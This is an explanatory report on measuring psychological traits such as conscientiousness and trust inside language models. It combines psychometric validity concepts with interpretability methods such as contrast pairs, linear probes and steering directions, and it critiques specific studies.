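# Measuring Psychological Traits Inside Language Models: Methods, Validity and Generalisation

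## What it means to look for a psychological trait inside a language model

Researchers who measure psychological traits inside language models take a concept that psychologists defined for people, such as conscientiousness, warmth or trust, and look for a matching pattern in the numbers a model computes as it processes text. A language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next; the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude both run on such models. Psychologists, computer scientists and organisational researchers all do this work. Some want to forecast or adjust a model's behaviour, and others want to know how a model represents the human concepts it learned from text. The methods come from two fields that developed separately, psychometrics (the study of psychological testing) and interpretability (the study of how neural networks work internally).

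### How psychologists measure what they cannot see

The University of Toronto's *Being conscientious is one of the strongest predictors of success* defines conscientious people as hard-working, orderly, self-controlled, responsible to others and inclined to follow rules. We cannot observe conscientiousness directly, but we infer it when a colleague meets deadlines, double-checks figures and ticks "agree" beside the statement "I follow a schedule". These behaviours are indicators, and the shared property we infer from them is a construct, which Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, defined as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance".

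A trait is a construct that describes a relatively stable tendency to respond in a certain way across situations. The Big Five, the standard model of human personality, consists of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a proneness to worry and distress, whose low end is emotional stability). Even in people, a trait is only loosely related to any single outcome. *Big five personality traits and performance* (2022), a synthesis of 54 meta-analyses with 554,778 participants, reports that conscientiousness had the strongest correlation with overall performance of the five traits, at 0.19 on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. A psychologist therefore cannot tell whether a conscientiousness test works just by checking it against job ratings.

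Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. The repetition can be a second sitting or a comparison of items within one sitting. Psychologists call the second kind internal consistency and usually report it as Cronbach's alpha, a coefficient that approaches 1 when a test's items rise and fall together. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading the score as a measure of the named construct. A conscientiousness test with twenty statements about tidy desks would be very reliable, but it would have poor construct validity because it would measure only tidiness.

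Cronbach and Meehl imagined a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. It also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aim. Anxiety fits all of these results and ambition does not, and the weak correlations are as important to that conclusion as the strong ones. Cronbach and Meehl called the web of expected relations around a construct its nomological network, and a claim about what a test measures is only as good as the network that researchers have checked. They also warned against treating internal consistency as validity, since items can correlate with one another for reasons unrelated to the construct.

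Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, restated a definition from 1989 that treats validity as a property of how a score is interpreted rather than of the test itself, so the same score can be valid evidence for one interpretation and poor evidence for another. Messick named two threats to validity. A measure may be too narrow and miss part of the construct, as with the tidy desks, or it may pick up reliable variation from something else, such as a habit of agreeing with any statement. Of the kinds of evidence that can help, Messick thought direct probes of the processes behind a response were "possibly most illuminating of all". With human test-takers, that meant asking them to think aloud. If a language model's weights are open, a researcher can record every intermediate number in its computation.

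### Tokens, layers and directions

Software splits the input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a list of numbers. Nearly all current models are Transformers, a design in which these lists pass through a stack of layers (32 in Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta). Each layer computes an update from a token's list and information from earlier tokens, then adds the update to the list. The running total is called the residual stream. In this report, an activation is the list of numbers at one layer and one token, usually taken from this stream. It has 4,096 entries in Llama 3 8B. The model uses the activation at the last layer to compute a probability for every possible next token.

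*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) describes how developers adjust a model's parameters, now billions of them, until its predictions match the statistics of real text. The result is a base model. Developers then usually train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer, which produces an instruct model. The distinction matters a good deal for trait measurement because the two versions can answer the same questions differently.

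An activation with *d* entries is a point in a *d*-dimensional space. The working hypothesis behind most of this research is that a concept may correspond to a direction in that space, so that activations lie further along it when more of the concept is present. If *v* is a vector of length 1 pointing that way and *h* is an activation, the score is the dot product

*s* = *h* · *v* = *h*₁*v*₁ + *h*₂*v*₂ + … + *h*_d*v*_d

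and a trait direction is a *v* meant to point from the low end of a trait to the high end. Researchers find *v* by comparing activations on texts that differ in the trait, or by training a simple classifier. Nothing guarantees that a given construct will fit a single direction. Some may need several, and some may have no tidy geometric counterpart at all.

In an early and simple demonstration, *Large language models know how the personality of public figures is perceived*, Cao and Kosinski (2024) collected 600 people's impressions of the Big Five traits of 226 public figures. They then fitted a linear regression to predict these impressions from the list of numbers that GPT-3 assigned to each figure's name. For figures outside the fitting sample, the predictions correlated between 0.78 and 0.88 with the human impressions, after a correction for measurement noise. The range fell to 0.53 to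 0.70 with likability and demographics held constant. So a fair part of what looked like five separate traits was general likability, the kind of contaminant Messick had in mind. The regression predicted how people perceived the public figures' traits and did not measure GPT-3's own dispositions.

### Why questionnaires were not enough

Many researchers have tried to measure a model's own dispositions by giving it a personality questionnaire. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) made the most thorough early attempt in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. They gave 18 models two Big Five inventories, one of 300 items and one of 44. A statistical analysis of reliability needs many respondents, so they created variation by combining 50 short biographies,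 five wordings of the instruction and five formats for the answer options into 1,250 prompts per model. For each item, they took the answer option to which the model gave the highest probability.

Instruct models gave consistent scores. The instruct version of Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM had reliabilities in the mid to high 0.90s, and its scores on the two inventories correlated 0.87 on average. The base version had alphas between −0.55 and 0.67, and its scores on the two inventories correlated 0.05. The consistency evidently came with instruction training. Serapio-García and colleagues also prompted the strongest models to adopt particular trait levels, had them write social media posts, and ran the posts through software that estimates personality from text. Questionnaire scores and text-based scores correlated 0.67, compared with 0.38 for people.

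Later studies found the same orderliness without assigning biographies to the models. Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?* (November 2026) describes a study in which Körner, Osterholz and Egloff gave seven models and 70 people Big Five and self-esteem questionnaires and some open questions, all in German. Each model was tested ten times, and its profile was fairly stable from one round to the next. The models scored higher than the people on conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability. They were mostly of an older generation (GPT-3.5, Llama 3, Gemma 2), but results for newer models are similar. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, GPT-5 averaged 4.69 out of 5 on conscientiousness over 20 repeats, with a standard deviation of 0.16. The human comparison group averaged 3.55, with a spread between individuals of 0.73.

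Stable answers can have dull causes, though. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, looked for one by exploiting a standard feature of good questionnaires. Some items are forward-keyed, so that agreement indicates more of the trait ("I worry about things", for neuroticism), and others are reverse-keyed ("I keep my cool"). They modelled the answer of respondent *i* to item *j* as

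*x*_ij = *m* + *k*_j(θ_i − *m*) + *b*_i + ε_ij

where *m* is the midpoint of the scale, *k* is +1 for forward items and −1 for reverse items, θ is the trait, *b* is a bias towards one end of the scale whatever the item asks, and ε is noise. Averaging over items gives θ + *b* for the forward set and 2*m* − θ + *b* for the reverse set. The trait enters the two averages with opposite signs and the bias with the same sign, so across respondents their covariance is the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait. A negative correlation means that traits dominate the differences between respondents, and a positive one means that bias does. Take a model that answers 4 to everything on a five-point scale. Half the difference between its averages is zero, which puts its trait at the midpoint, and the whole departure from 3 counts as bias.

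The correlations ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 across the Big Five among 20,993 people, but from +0.61 to +0.81 among 56 instruct models. Meyer and colleagues attribute 81 to 90% of the variation between models to response bias, compared with 9 to 16% in people. Five of the models gave the same number for every item, but excluding them did not change the sign of any correlation. Of the 56 models, 46 were small open ones with no more than 70 billion parameters. The ten proprietary models showed less bias, so the percentages probably overstate the problem for the systems most people use. Even so, this much bias makes it hard to tell whether a difference between two models' profiles reflects a difference in personality.

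For most purposes, it matters more whether a model's answers match its behaviour. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 18 models: six base models, their instruct versions and six larger instruct models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Instruction training again made the questionnaire profiles steadier, reducing the variability of Big Five scores by 40%. The 12 instruct models then completed tasks adapted from psychology: a card game to measure risk-taking, a word-association test of social bias, factual questions with confidence ratings to measure honesty, and moral dilemmas in which a user disagrees, to test whether the model changes its answer to agree with the user. Human studies provided an expected direction for most pairings of trait and task. About 24% of the associations were statistically significant, and 52% of those were in the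 expected direction, compared with the 50% expected by chance. One model, the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3, did clearly better than chance, at 82%.

This evidence of a gap is weaker than it looks from the headline numbers, because human links between a trait and a single task are often small. Han and colleagues' model-by-model analysis also relates traits to behaviour across repeated runs of the same model, whereas the human findings concern differences between people. Their prompting experiment is stronger evidence. Telling models to be agreeable sharply raised their agreeableness scores on questionnaires but had little or inconsistent effect on sycophancy, the tendency to go along with the user's opinion.

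Human traits may be the wrong vocabulary for models, but a questionnaire based on models' own behaviour also barely matched, on average, how people rated their output. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about things models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers, and put each item to 25 models 30 times. The answers formed five factors, all with alphas of at least 0.93. Contreras then had 151 people rate samples of the models' ordinary output on the same five dimensions. The average correlation between questionnaire score and human rating was 0.09. Noise in the ratings would have allowed correlations of 0.55 to 0.78, so noise alone does not explain the result. The correlation for verbosity was higher, at 0.40, although that figure is uncertain with only 25 models.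 For guardedness, where the human ratings were most reliable, it was −0.14.

The 0.67 correlation that Serapio-García and colleagues found comes from an experiment that used the same personality description in the prompts for the questionnaire and the posts. It therefore mostly reflects models following one instruction in two formats. This is a real ability, and an assigned personality can sometimes affect a model's choices as well as its prose. Hedrih (2026), in *How steering an AI's personality changes the way it interacts with others*, reports that agreeableness was the dominant factor promoting cooperation in three models. But the correlation is weak evidence of what a model is disposed to do when nobody has assigned it a personality.

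This is why researchers are interested in model internals. A questionnaire answer is generated text, and its odd format can introduce biases of its own. Researchers can record activations during any task, including the behaviour they care about. They can also alter activations and observe the effect, which they cannot do with a questionnaire score. But a measurement taken from activations is still only an indicator of a trait. It can be as reliable as Contreras's scales and predict behaviour just as poorly.

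### Four claims that need different evidence

A paper that reports a direction for, say, agreeableness may be making any of four claims.

- The trait is decodable from activations. The evidence is how accurately a direction or classifier fitted on some texts recovers the trait in texts that played no part in the fitting.
- Traits are organised in the model as they are in people. Here one compares the pattern of similarities among the model's trait directions with the pattern of correlations among the same traits in human data.
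- The direction can change behaviour. This takes an intervention, usually steering, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model generates text and comparing the result with that of control directions.
- The model has the trait. Support would have to come from scores that stay stable across situations without an assigned persona, predict independently measured behaviour, and fit the other relations that the theory of the trait leads one to expect.

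A single experiment can find evidence for one of these but not another. Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, fed the 60 statements of a Big Five inventory to instruct models from four developers and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to tell which of the five traits each statement was about. Accuracy was already high a fifth of the way through the layers, so the information is decodable. Its organisation differed from the human pattern, in which agreeableness and conscientiousness tend to go together. The sets of neurons that responded selectively to each of these two traits had relatively little overlap, although the selection method favoured neurons that separate one trait from the rest, which works against finding overlap. When Harada and Hamada set selective neurons to extreme values, the probe's output switched to the intended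 trait more than 80% of the time for some traits. The label that the model itself generated switched at most about half the time, and often to an unintended trait.

None of this is evidence about whether the models are agreeable or conscientious. Recognising that a statement concerns agreeableness requires knowing personality vocabulary, which a disagreeable person may also know. In *LLMs Aren't Human*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) compared models' responses to personality tests with six defining characteristics of human personality and found none fully met. They conclude that such tests do not measure a construct equivalent to human personality when given to a model.

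## Choosing the construct and writing the examples

Measuring a trait starts with deciding whose trait the score will describe. The sentence "I checked every figure twice before I sent the report" would probably score high on a direction for conscientiousness wherever it appeared, but the meaning of the score depends on how the sentence got there.

| Whose trait | How the sentence arises | What the score describes |
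|---|---|---|
| The model's usual character | The model writes it about work it has just done for a user | How the model presents its own work |
| A role the model plays | The model writes it after an instruction to play a meticulous accountant | How the model portrays such a person |
| The author or subject of a text | A user pastes it from a colleague's email | The impression the colleague gives |
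| The meaning of the trait word | A researcher contrasts it with "I sent the report without checking it" | How the model encodes the concept |

Even when a model is describing its own work, its claim to have checked the figures is evidence of conscientiousness only if it did check them.

### How models keep characters apart

The evidence so far suggests that a model does not store its own traits separately from everyone else's. *Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) tested the open model Qwen3-32B on 10,000 prompts that each described eight characters. Each four-sentence description implied one of 15 traits, such as organised, patient or honest, without naming it. Classifiers trained on the activations at the full stops could identify a character's trait almost perfectly from that character's own description. They could also often identify it from the next character's description, but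 along a different direction. The classifier weights for "current character" and "previous character" had a correlation of only 0.11. The results were the same when the user and the assistant described themselves instead of invented characters. A direction fitted on descriptions of people will therefore tend to pick up the traits of whoever the text is currently about.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found a similar arrangement for emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The current speaker's emotion and the other speaker's emotion lay along nearly perpendicular directions. These directions were not specific to the user or the assistant, and they barely changed when the speakers were two generic people instead.

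The same researchers looked for a direction that would track a character's emotional state throughout a conversation, even when the character hid it or talked about something else. Their classifier picked the correct emotion out of 15 between 71 and 83% of the time in four kinds of dialogue, and 39% of the time in a fifth. But the ordinary documents that activated it most had little emotional content, and the researchers concluded that it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. This result may not carry over to traits, which are supposed to last longer than emotions. Still, it is a reason not to assume that models contain a persistent record of their character that a probe could find.

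*The Assistant Axis* (2026) represents a model's usual character as a direction, calculated as the average activation when the model answers questions as itself, minus the average when it answers the same questions while fully playing various roles. In Qwen 3 32B, the traits whose directions lay closest to the assistant's end included transparent, grounded and flexible, while enigmatic, subversive and dramatic lay towards the other end. These results depend on the roles chosen for comparison, so a different set could place the traits differently. A researcher who wants to know whether a model is conscientious should at least take activations from the model's own replies, with no persona in the prompt, on tasks where care makes a difference.

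### Where constructs come from

The quickest way to choose a construct is to make a list of trait words. Sofroniew and colleagues started from 171 words for emotions. A list can also include traits that no human questionnaire covers, such as a tendency to state invented facts. But a word on a list has no nomological network. Nobody has worked out what a score for "enigmatic" should correlate with, so it is hard to tell when the score is wrong. Two researchers who both measure "warmth" may also mean different things by it.

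To reduce this problem, *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) draws 53 traits from published work in clinical psychology, personality psychology, education and AI agents. Each trait has a description, references and 40 questions designed to bring it out. The questions may still not capture the published definitions, but critics can check them against those definitions.

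Their results also show why some constructs are poorly suited to a model. All nine traits for AI agents, such as resourceful and goal-oriented, were already strongly present in the ordinary answers of the two models they tested, Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. A trait that a model nearly always displays leaves little variation to measure. Of 17 traits concerning how a clinician treats patients, six were strongly present by default in both models, and all six were among the seven that a psychologist had independently marked as desirable. A direction labelled "empathy" could easily be one that mostly separates good answers from bad ones.

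Validated inventories supply definitions, items and human data for comparison. The IPIP-NEO-120 measures the Big Five with 120 items. HEXACO, a rival model, adds a sixth dimension called honesty-humility, which covers sincerity, fairness and a lack of greed. *Measure what Matters* (2025) gives a sample item, "I would never accept a bribe, even if it were very large", and notes that researchers have replicated the structure of the 100-item HEXACO inventory across languages and cultures. *The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026) chose HEXACO over the Big Five because honesty-humility bears directly on deception.

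But an inventory is validated on people's answers to its items, and that validation is easily lost when researchers move from the items to a model's activations. In *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026) used several established inventories to test the effects of steering, but not to obtain their directions. For those, they asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to portray a person who was, for example, "neurotic" or "not neurotic", generated 35,000 statements for each pole, and kept 500 that were fluent and not too similar to one another. The directions therefore depend on what one small model associates with an adjective. They found their statements similar on average to those from an earlier pipeline, but a language model wrote those as well.

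*PERSONA* (2026) borrows even less, using the Big Five names with its own definitions of the poles. It labels high conscientiousness "dependable" and low conscientiousness "careless", but describes a careless person as spontaneous, flexible and comfortable with improvisation, among other things, which many people would take as compliments. A model will produce different examples depending on whether it follows the label or the description, and neither definition has the supporting evidence that readers would expect from a Big Five name.

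Theories from organisational research are a third source. They are unusually testable because they specify how constructs relate to one another, for example that a colleague's honesty affects whether people trust her, and that trust affects whether they check her work. But the researcher has to use technical meanings that differ from everyday ones, and often has to choose between competing theories.

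### How to write a contrast pair

A contrast pair consists of two texts that are meant to differ only in the trait. With *N* pairs and *h*(*x*) for the activation on text *x*, the simplest trait direction is the average difference

*v* = (1/*N*) Σ [*h*(*x*ᵢ⁺) − *h*(*x*ᵢ⁻)]

Anything that the two texts in a pair share, such as the situation, largely cancels in the subtraction. Accidental differences, such as a longer word in one text, average out as the number of pairs grows. Consistent differences between the poles remain however many pairs there are. For example, if the high-conscientiousness texts are always more formal, the direction will point partly towards formality.

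The examples in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) show how easily a pair of prompts can differ in more than the intended trait. The pair for formality is "Draft a professional email summarizing quarterly performance" and "Text a friend about how the quarter went". These prompts also differ in the medium, the audience and probably the length of the reply. A better pair would ask for an email to the same team about the same results, once in formal and once in informal language.

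Here is a bad pair for conscientiousness:

- High: "As lead accountant, I reviewed all 340 entries, corrected two errors and delivered the report a day early."
- Low: "ugh, totally forgot about the report lol"

The texts differ in occupation, length, tone, mood and outcome, and a reader would approve of only one of the writers. A repaired version keeps all of that nearly constant:

- High: "Dana set aside Thursday to check the figures and sent the report on Friday."
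- Low: "Dana accepted her first pass at the figures and sent the report on Friday."

Both sentences have 14 words and describe the same person, task and result. Neither contains a trait word, and both choices could be reasonable. One pair would measure only checking, so a full set needs others about order, punctuality and keeping promises. The set should also vary the names, settings and verbs, so that no single word always marks one pole of the trait.

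Paired texts can be matched too closely. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) used pairs like "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad", with 100 different subjects for each concept. Changing only the final word removes nearly every confound, but the resulting direction may represent little beyond that word's meaning. Sofroniew and colleagues used a neater design to test their emotion directions. They wrote a message, containing no emotion words, in which a user reports taking Tylenol for back pain, and changed only the number, from a safe dose to a dangerous one. A rise in the fear score must therefore come from what the number implies.

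For traits, *Your LLM, Your Style* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has the most careful design. It uses 3,200 scenarios written for 20 patterns of behaviour, taken from HEXACO facets, a Big Five inventory, and scales for risk-taking, conformity and impulsiveness. In each scenario, the model has to choose, advise or act, and both options are sensible. For organisation, it can start with a loose arrangement and adapt it, or settle on fixed categories first. This keeps the model from simply picking the answer that sounds better, which was the problem with the clinician traits.

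Liu and colleagues also compared final responses with short rationales, written for the same scenarios, that explained why a way of acting was attractive. Steering with directions from the responses changed the intended behaviour, but often also made the model dismissive or lazy. Directions from the rationales caused less of this drift. This may be because responses contain facts and formatting unrelated to the trait.

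Answer labels can act as a confound, because a classifier may learn to detect the label instead of the trait. In one version of their method, Blas and colleagues asked models whether a statement described them and recorded activations on a supplied "Yes" or "No". Classifiers trained on these activations separated the two poles of every construct perfectly, in every layer of 14 models. When they used activations on the statements themselves, classifiers reached perfect accuracy in only 0.6% of cases. Blas and colleagues attributed the difference to the words "Yes" and "No". *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes the same problem in a reasoning task, where correct answers nearly always had one label and errors the other. The proposed remedies include balancing the examples within each label. For a questionnaire, that means using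 enough reverse-keyed items that "Yes" occurs equally often at both poles.

A model can also refuse to write one side of the contrast. When Zeng and colleagues asked gpt-oss-20b for examples of an "evil" persona, it refused every time, so they had no positive texts and had to take the direction from a further-trained version of the model. Partial refusals are harder to spot because the procedure still produces a direction, but that direction partly represents refusal rather than the trait. Researchers therefore need to read a sample of the texts from both poles before computing the direction.

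A direction found in one fixed situation may work only in that situation. The alternative is to vary everything except the construct at random, as Ma (2025) did with sociological variables in *Computational Basis of LLM's Decision Making in Social Simulation*. Llama 3.1 8B played 1,000 rounds of the Dictator Game, in which one player decides how much of $20 to give to another. Ma randomly varied the model's assigned gender and age, whether the choice was framed as giving or taking, and whether the players would meet afterwards. The direction for gender was the average activation over rounds with a female persona minus the average over rounds with a male one. Since age, framing and meeting varied at random, their influence should mostly cancel.

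Ma then removed the overlap with the other variables' directions, kept the part that pointed along the model's decision to give, and injected it at 31 layers and 61 strengths, including negative ones. Ma ran another 1,000 rounds for each of the 1,891 combinations. The female persona had a significant effect on giving in 320 combinations (17%), and the effect was positive in 315 of those, whether Ma had added or subtracted the direction. Injection strength had almost no correlation with effect size.

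Ma suggests that the model's representations interact in complex ways, but a simpler explanation is that the injections had no effect. Without any injection, the regression coefficient for a female persona was 0.211, with a standard error of about 0.19. If that were the true value and the injections didn't change it, about a fifth of the combinations would still be significant, nearly all of them positive, which is close to what Ma observed. Randomising the other variables is a sound way to build a contrast, but this experiment gives little reason to think that the direction controls the influence of gender.

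### Trust as a worked case

Trust is harder to handle than conscientiousness because it is a relation between two people and usually concerns something in particular. A direction labelled "trust" could correspond to a general readiness to trust people, which is a trait. It could also correspond to trust in a certain colleague or to that colleague's trustworthiness, neither of which is a trait.

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's 1995 theory separates trust from its causes and effects. It defines trust as the willingness to be vulnerable to another person's actions, based on expectations about how that person will behave. Three qualities of the other person shape these expectations. Ability means having the relevant skills, benevolence means wanting to do right by the person who trusts, and integrity means being honest and sticking to acceptable principles. Trust leads people to take risks in the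 relationship, as when a manager stops checking an accountant's work.

Castelfranchi and Falcone give a more cognitive account, in which trust is a mental state. Someone who trusts another person has goals and plans that depend on her, and holds beliefs about her, mainly that she is competent, willing and predictable. Both theories include competence, but Mayer and colleagues put more weight on vulnerability and good intentions, while Castelfranchi and Falcone put more on goals and on what the other person can be expected to do.

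In *Evaluating LLM Alignment With Human Trust Models*, Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues (2026) asked which theory best matches how a language model represents trust. They used GPT-J-6B, a base model with 6 billion parameters that the research group EleutherAI released in 2021. They included the two theories above and three others: Marsh's computational theory, McAllister's distinction between trust based on judgement and trust based on feeling, and McKnight's account of trust between people who have just met. They reduced each theory to a list of five to ten terms, such as competence, reputation or honesty.

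For each term, Debnath and colleagues had GPT-4o write 100 one-line stories that showed the quality and 100 that showed its opposite. All the stories were about Katherine and Alice, two software engineers on the same team. For willingness, they prompted it for a story where "Katherine demonstrates willingness to help Alice complete her work", then replaced "willingness" with "unwillingness" in a second prompt. Another pair of prompts swapped the two women. They ran the stories through GPT-J, averaged the activations over all tokens and stories in each set, and subtracted the average for the opposite from the average for the quality. They then averaged the result over all 28 layers to get one vector of 4,096 numbers for each term.

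To decide what counts as a high cosine similarity, they built two vectors in the same way for each of 30 emotions and attitudes, one for Katherine's towards Alice and one for Alice's towards Katherine, and compared all 60 with one another. The top 20% of pairs had cosines above 0.6, so they used 0.6 as the threshold. They then compared every term with the vector for Katherine's trust in Alice. The last column below gives the averages recalculated from their published cosines, leaving out two terms.

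| Theory | Average cosine with trust | Terms above 0.6 | Average without benevolence and risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castelfranchi | 0.7303 | 8 of 10 | 0.730 |
| Marsh | 0.6973 | 7 of 9 | 0.697 |
| McAllister | 0.6704 | 4 of 5 | 0.670 |
| McKnight | 0.6640 | 5 of 6 | 0.826 |
| Mayer | 0.4530 | 5 of 9 | 0.725 |

Debnath and colleagues conclude that GPT-J's representation of trust is closest to Castelfranchi's theory, which has both the highest average score and the most terms above the threshold. But counting terms favours theories that list more of them, and McKnight's theory has the highest proportion above the threshold. The ranking by average also depends on two terms, benevolence (−0.14) and risk (−0.85), which put Mayer's theory last even though ability scored 0.86 and integrity 0.56. If those two terms are removed, Mayer's theory is level with Castelfranchi's, and McKnight's moves from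 fourth place to first.

So the ranking depends heavily on whether the stories for two terms, risk and benevolence, captured what the theories mean by them. The risk stories probably didn't, because the prompts asked for stories in which Katherine is, or is not, willing to take a risk to help Alice, which describes courage or generosity. In Mayer's theory, the risk lies in depending on Alice, so a suitable pair would have Katherine let Alice release new code without a review in one story and review it first in the other. For benevolence, the positive stories showed kind and selfless help, while the negative ones showed spite and deliberate harm, although a lack of benevolence is usually closer to indifference.

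The stories are also poorly matched. In the published example for Alice's willingness to help, the two stories differ in topic and in who acts first. In the positive story, Alice plans a team-building event because Katherine is busy. In the negative one, Katherine asks for help setting up software and Alice suggests she try IT support.

Random vectors are a poor baseline for the 0.6 threshold, because the vectors compared here come from stories with the same characters, the same office and the same author. Two random vectors with 4,096 entries have a cosine near zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√4096, or about 0.016, whereas a fifth of the emotion pairs also passed 0.6. The emotions were half favourable and half unfavourable, so about half of all pairs combined two of the same kind. If the vectors largely separate pleasant stories from unpleasant ones, a term could pass the threshold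 just by being favourable. Consistent with this, experience (0.90) and reputation (0.90) were closer to trust than honesty was (0.74). Favourability can't explain everything, since benevolence is as favourable as any term on the lists and still scored below zero. A better comparison would use good qualities that have little to do with trust, such as creativity or a sense of humour, in stories about the same two people.

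Ma also cautions against relying on cosines, citing work which shows that training can stretch or shrink the axes of a vector space, changing the cosines without affecting the predictions. In the Dictator Game, the direction for gender had a moderate cosine with the direction for giving, but a negligible dot product with it once Ma had removed the gender direction's overlap with the other variables. Ma therefore uses cosines only to judge direction and uses dot products to judge strength.

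Even if a better experiment removed all of these problems and still put Castelfranchi's theory first, the result would apply only to GPT-J, a small model from 2021 without instruction training. Debnath and colleagues acknowledge that they tested a single model and plan to examine others. Testing more models would still not settle which theory of human trust is right. In Mayer's theory, ability, benevolence and integrity cause trust, and trust causes risk-taking. Causes needn't resemble their effects, so a low cosine between risk and trust doesn't count against the theory. The average cosine also gives every term equal weight and leaves out the relations between terms, which are most of what a theory adds to a list of words. At best, the method shows which theory's vocabulary is closest to the way people write about trust. A test of the theories themselves would vary a colleague's ability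 while holding her benevolence constant, and measure whether people become more willing to depend on her.

### When people supply the labels

In the GPT-J study, a language model wrote all the examples, and the trust they describe is a fictional character's. *Do You Trust Me?* (Yeo, Churina and Jaidka, 2026) instead uses 1,400 accounts of consumer experiences that human readers had rated for trustworthiness on a five-point scale. The people who wrote the accounts had reported their own feelings and their view of the situation, such as how fair it was. Yeo and colleagues ran the accounts through three instruct models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained a classifier on the output of each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, to distinguish accounts rated 3 or higher from the rest.

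The best head reached 66.5% accuracy in Llama, 61.8% in Qwen and 66.9% in Mistral. These figures are modest and somewhat inflated, because Llama has about a thousand heads and the test set had only 280 accounts. If the two classes were the same size, the best of a thousand uninformative heads could get close to 60% by chance. Fairness, certainty and the author's own accountability were among the qualities the classifiers decoded best. Yeo and colleagues connect this with psychological theories in which the same qualities matter for trust. But joy was also easy to decode, and two qualities can both be decodable without being related.

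This design has the advantage of a clear label, which records how trustworthy readers found an account. The classifier's score can be checked against those ratings. However, the accounts differ in length, topic and tone, so the classifier may rely on anything that correlates with high ratings. The score also describes a text and its author rather than the model.

That doesn't matter when nobody is interested in the model's own character. Management researchers, for example, often want to measure what companies write about environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand, 2026) used four language models to do this. For each of the three topics, experts had marked whether each of 2,000 sentences, mostly from company reports and news articles, concerned the topic. A linear probe on the best model's activations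 agreed with the experts on 95.1% of environmental, 92.2% of social and 86.3% of governance sentences. Classifiers that other researchers had trained specifically for the task did better by between 0.6 and 3.3 percentage points.

Hazenoot and colleagues also used the expert labels to test whether probing a model's activations works better than asking the model directly whether a sentence concerns the topic. On the same test sentences, the probe was more accurate in all 12 combinations of model and topic, by an average of 6.1 points. But its advantage over simpler methods was sometimes tiny. For governance, a classifier based on counts of words and word pairs reached 85.6%, less than a point below the best probe. A trait study that omits the comparison with such a classifier can't show that its direction captures more than vocabulary.

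The researchers placed each sentence inside a fixed instruction, usually with a definition of the topic, and small changes to the instruction's wording noticeably affected the results. Across seven versions of the governance instruction, the probe's accuracy varied by 3 to 5 points, and the accuracy of a more elaborate method for extracting directions varied by 7 to 9.

The experts had only marked sentences as relevant or not, so their labels could not show whether the scores measure degree. Hazenoot and colleagues tested this with ten-sentence paragraphs containing different numbers of relevant sentences. When they averaged activations over all the tokens, the rank correlation between the probe's score and the number of relevant sentences was between 0.82 and 0.93. This shows that the score tracks how much of a paragraph concerns a topic, which is different from how strongly any one sentence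 does. A single sentence can express a personality trait more or less strongly, so testing a trait score properly would require examples that people have rated on a graded scale.

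## Turning activations into a trait score

Once a researcher has good contrast pairs, computing a trait score takes a few lines of code. The score depends mostly on choices that the formulas don't specify, such as which tokens to record, which layer to use and where to set the zero point.

### The procedure

1. Run every text through the model and save the activations at each layer and token. If the model wrote the text itself, the researcher can save them during generation or feed the finished text back in, as *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) did with Qwen 2.5-7B. Both routes give essentially the same numbers if the prompt is the same.
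2. Reduce each text to one activation per layer, either by keeping the last token or by averaging over tokens.
3. Average over the high texts to get μ⁺ and over the low texts to get μ⁻, then subtract: *d* = μ⁺ − μ⁻.
4. Divide by the length of the difference, *v* = *d*/‖*d*‖, so that scores don't depend on how far apart the two groups were.
5. Record the activation *h* of a new text in the same way, and measure how far it lies along *v* from the midpoint *m* = (μ⁺ + μ⁻)/2:

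*s* = (*h* − *m*) · *v*

*Persona Non Grata* (2026) is a typical application. It uses 200 sentence pairs for each Big Five trait, matched for length, topic and syntax, and keeps only the activations at the last token of each sentence.

Real activations have thousands of entries, but this example uses three. Suppose the activations average (3, 1, 0) for the high texts and (1, 1, 2) for the low texts. The difference is (2, 0, −2), and dividing it by its length, √8 = 2.828, gives *v* = (0.707, 0, −0.707). The midpoint is (2, 1, 1). A new text has the activation (3, 4, 1). Subtracting the midpoint leaves (1, 3, 0), so the score is 1 × 0.707 + 3 × 0 + 0 × (−0.707) = 0.707. The high mean scores 1.414, so the new text is halfway from the midpoint to the high mean along *v*.

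The new text's second entry is 4, while both groups averaged 1, but this doesn't affect the score because the second entry of *v* is zero. A text can therefore be quite unlike the ones used to build the direction without this showing in its score.

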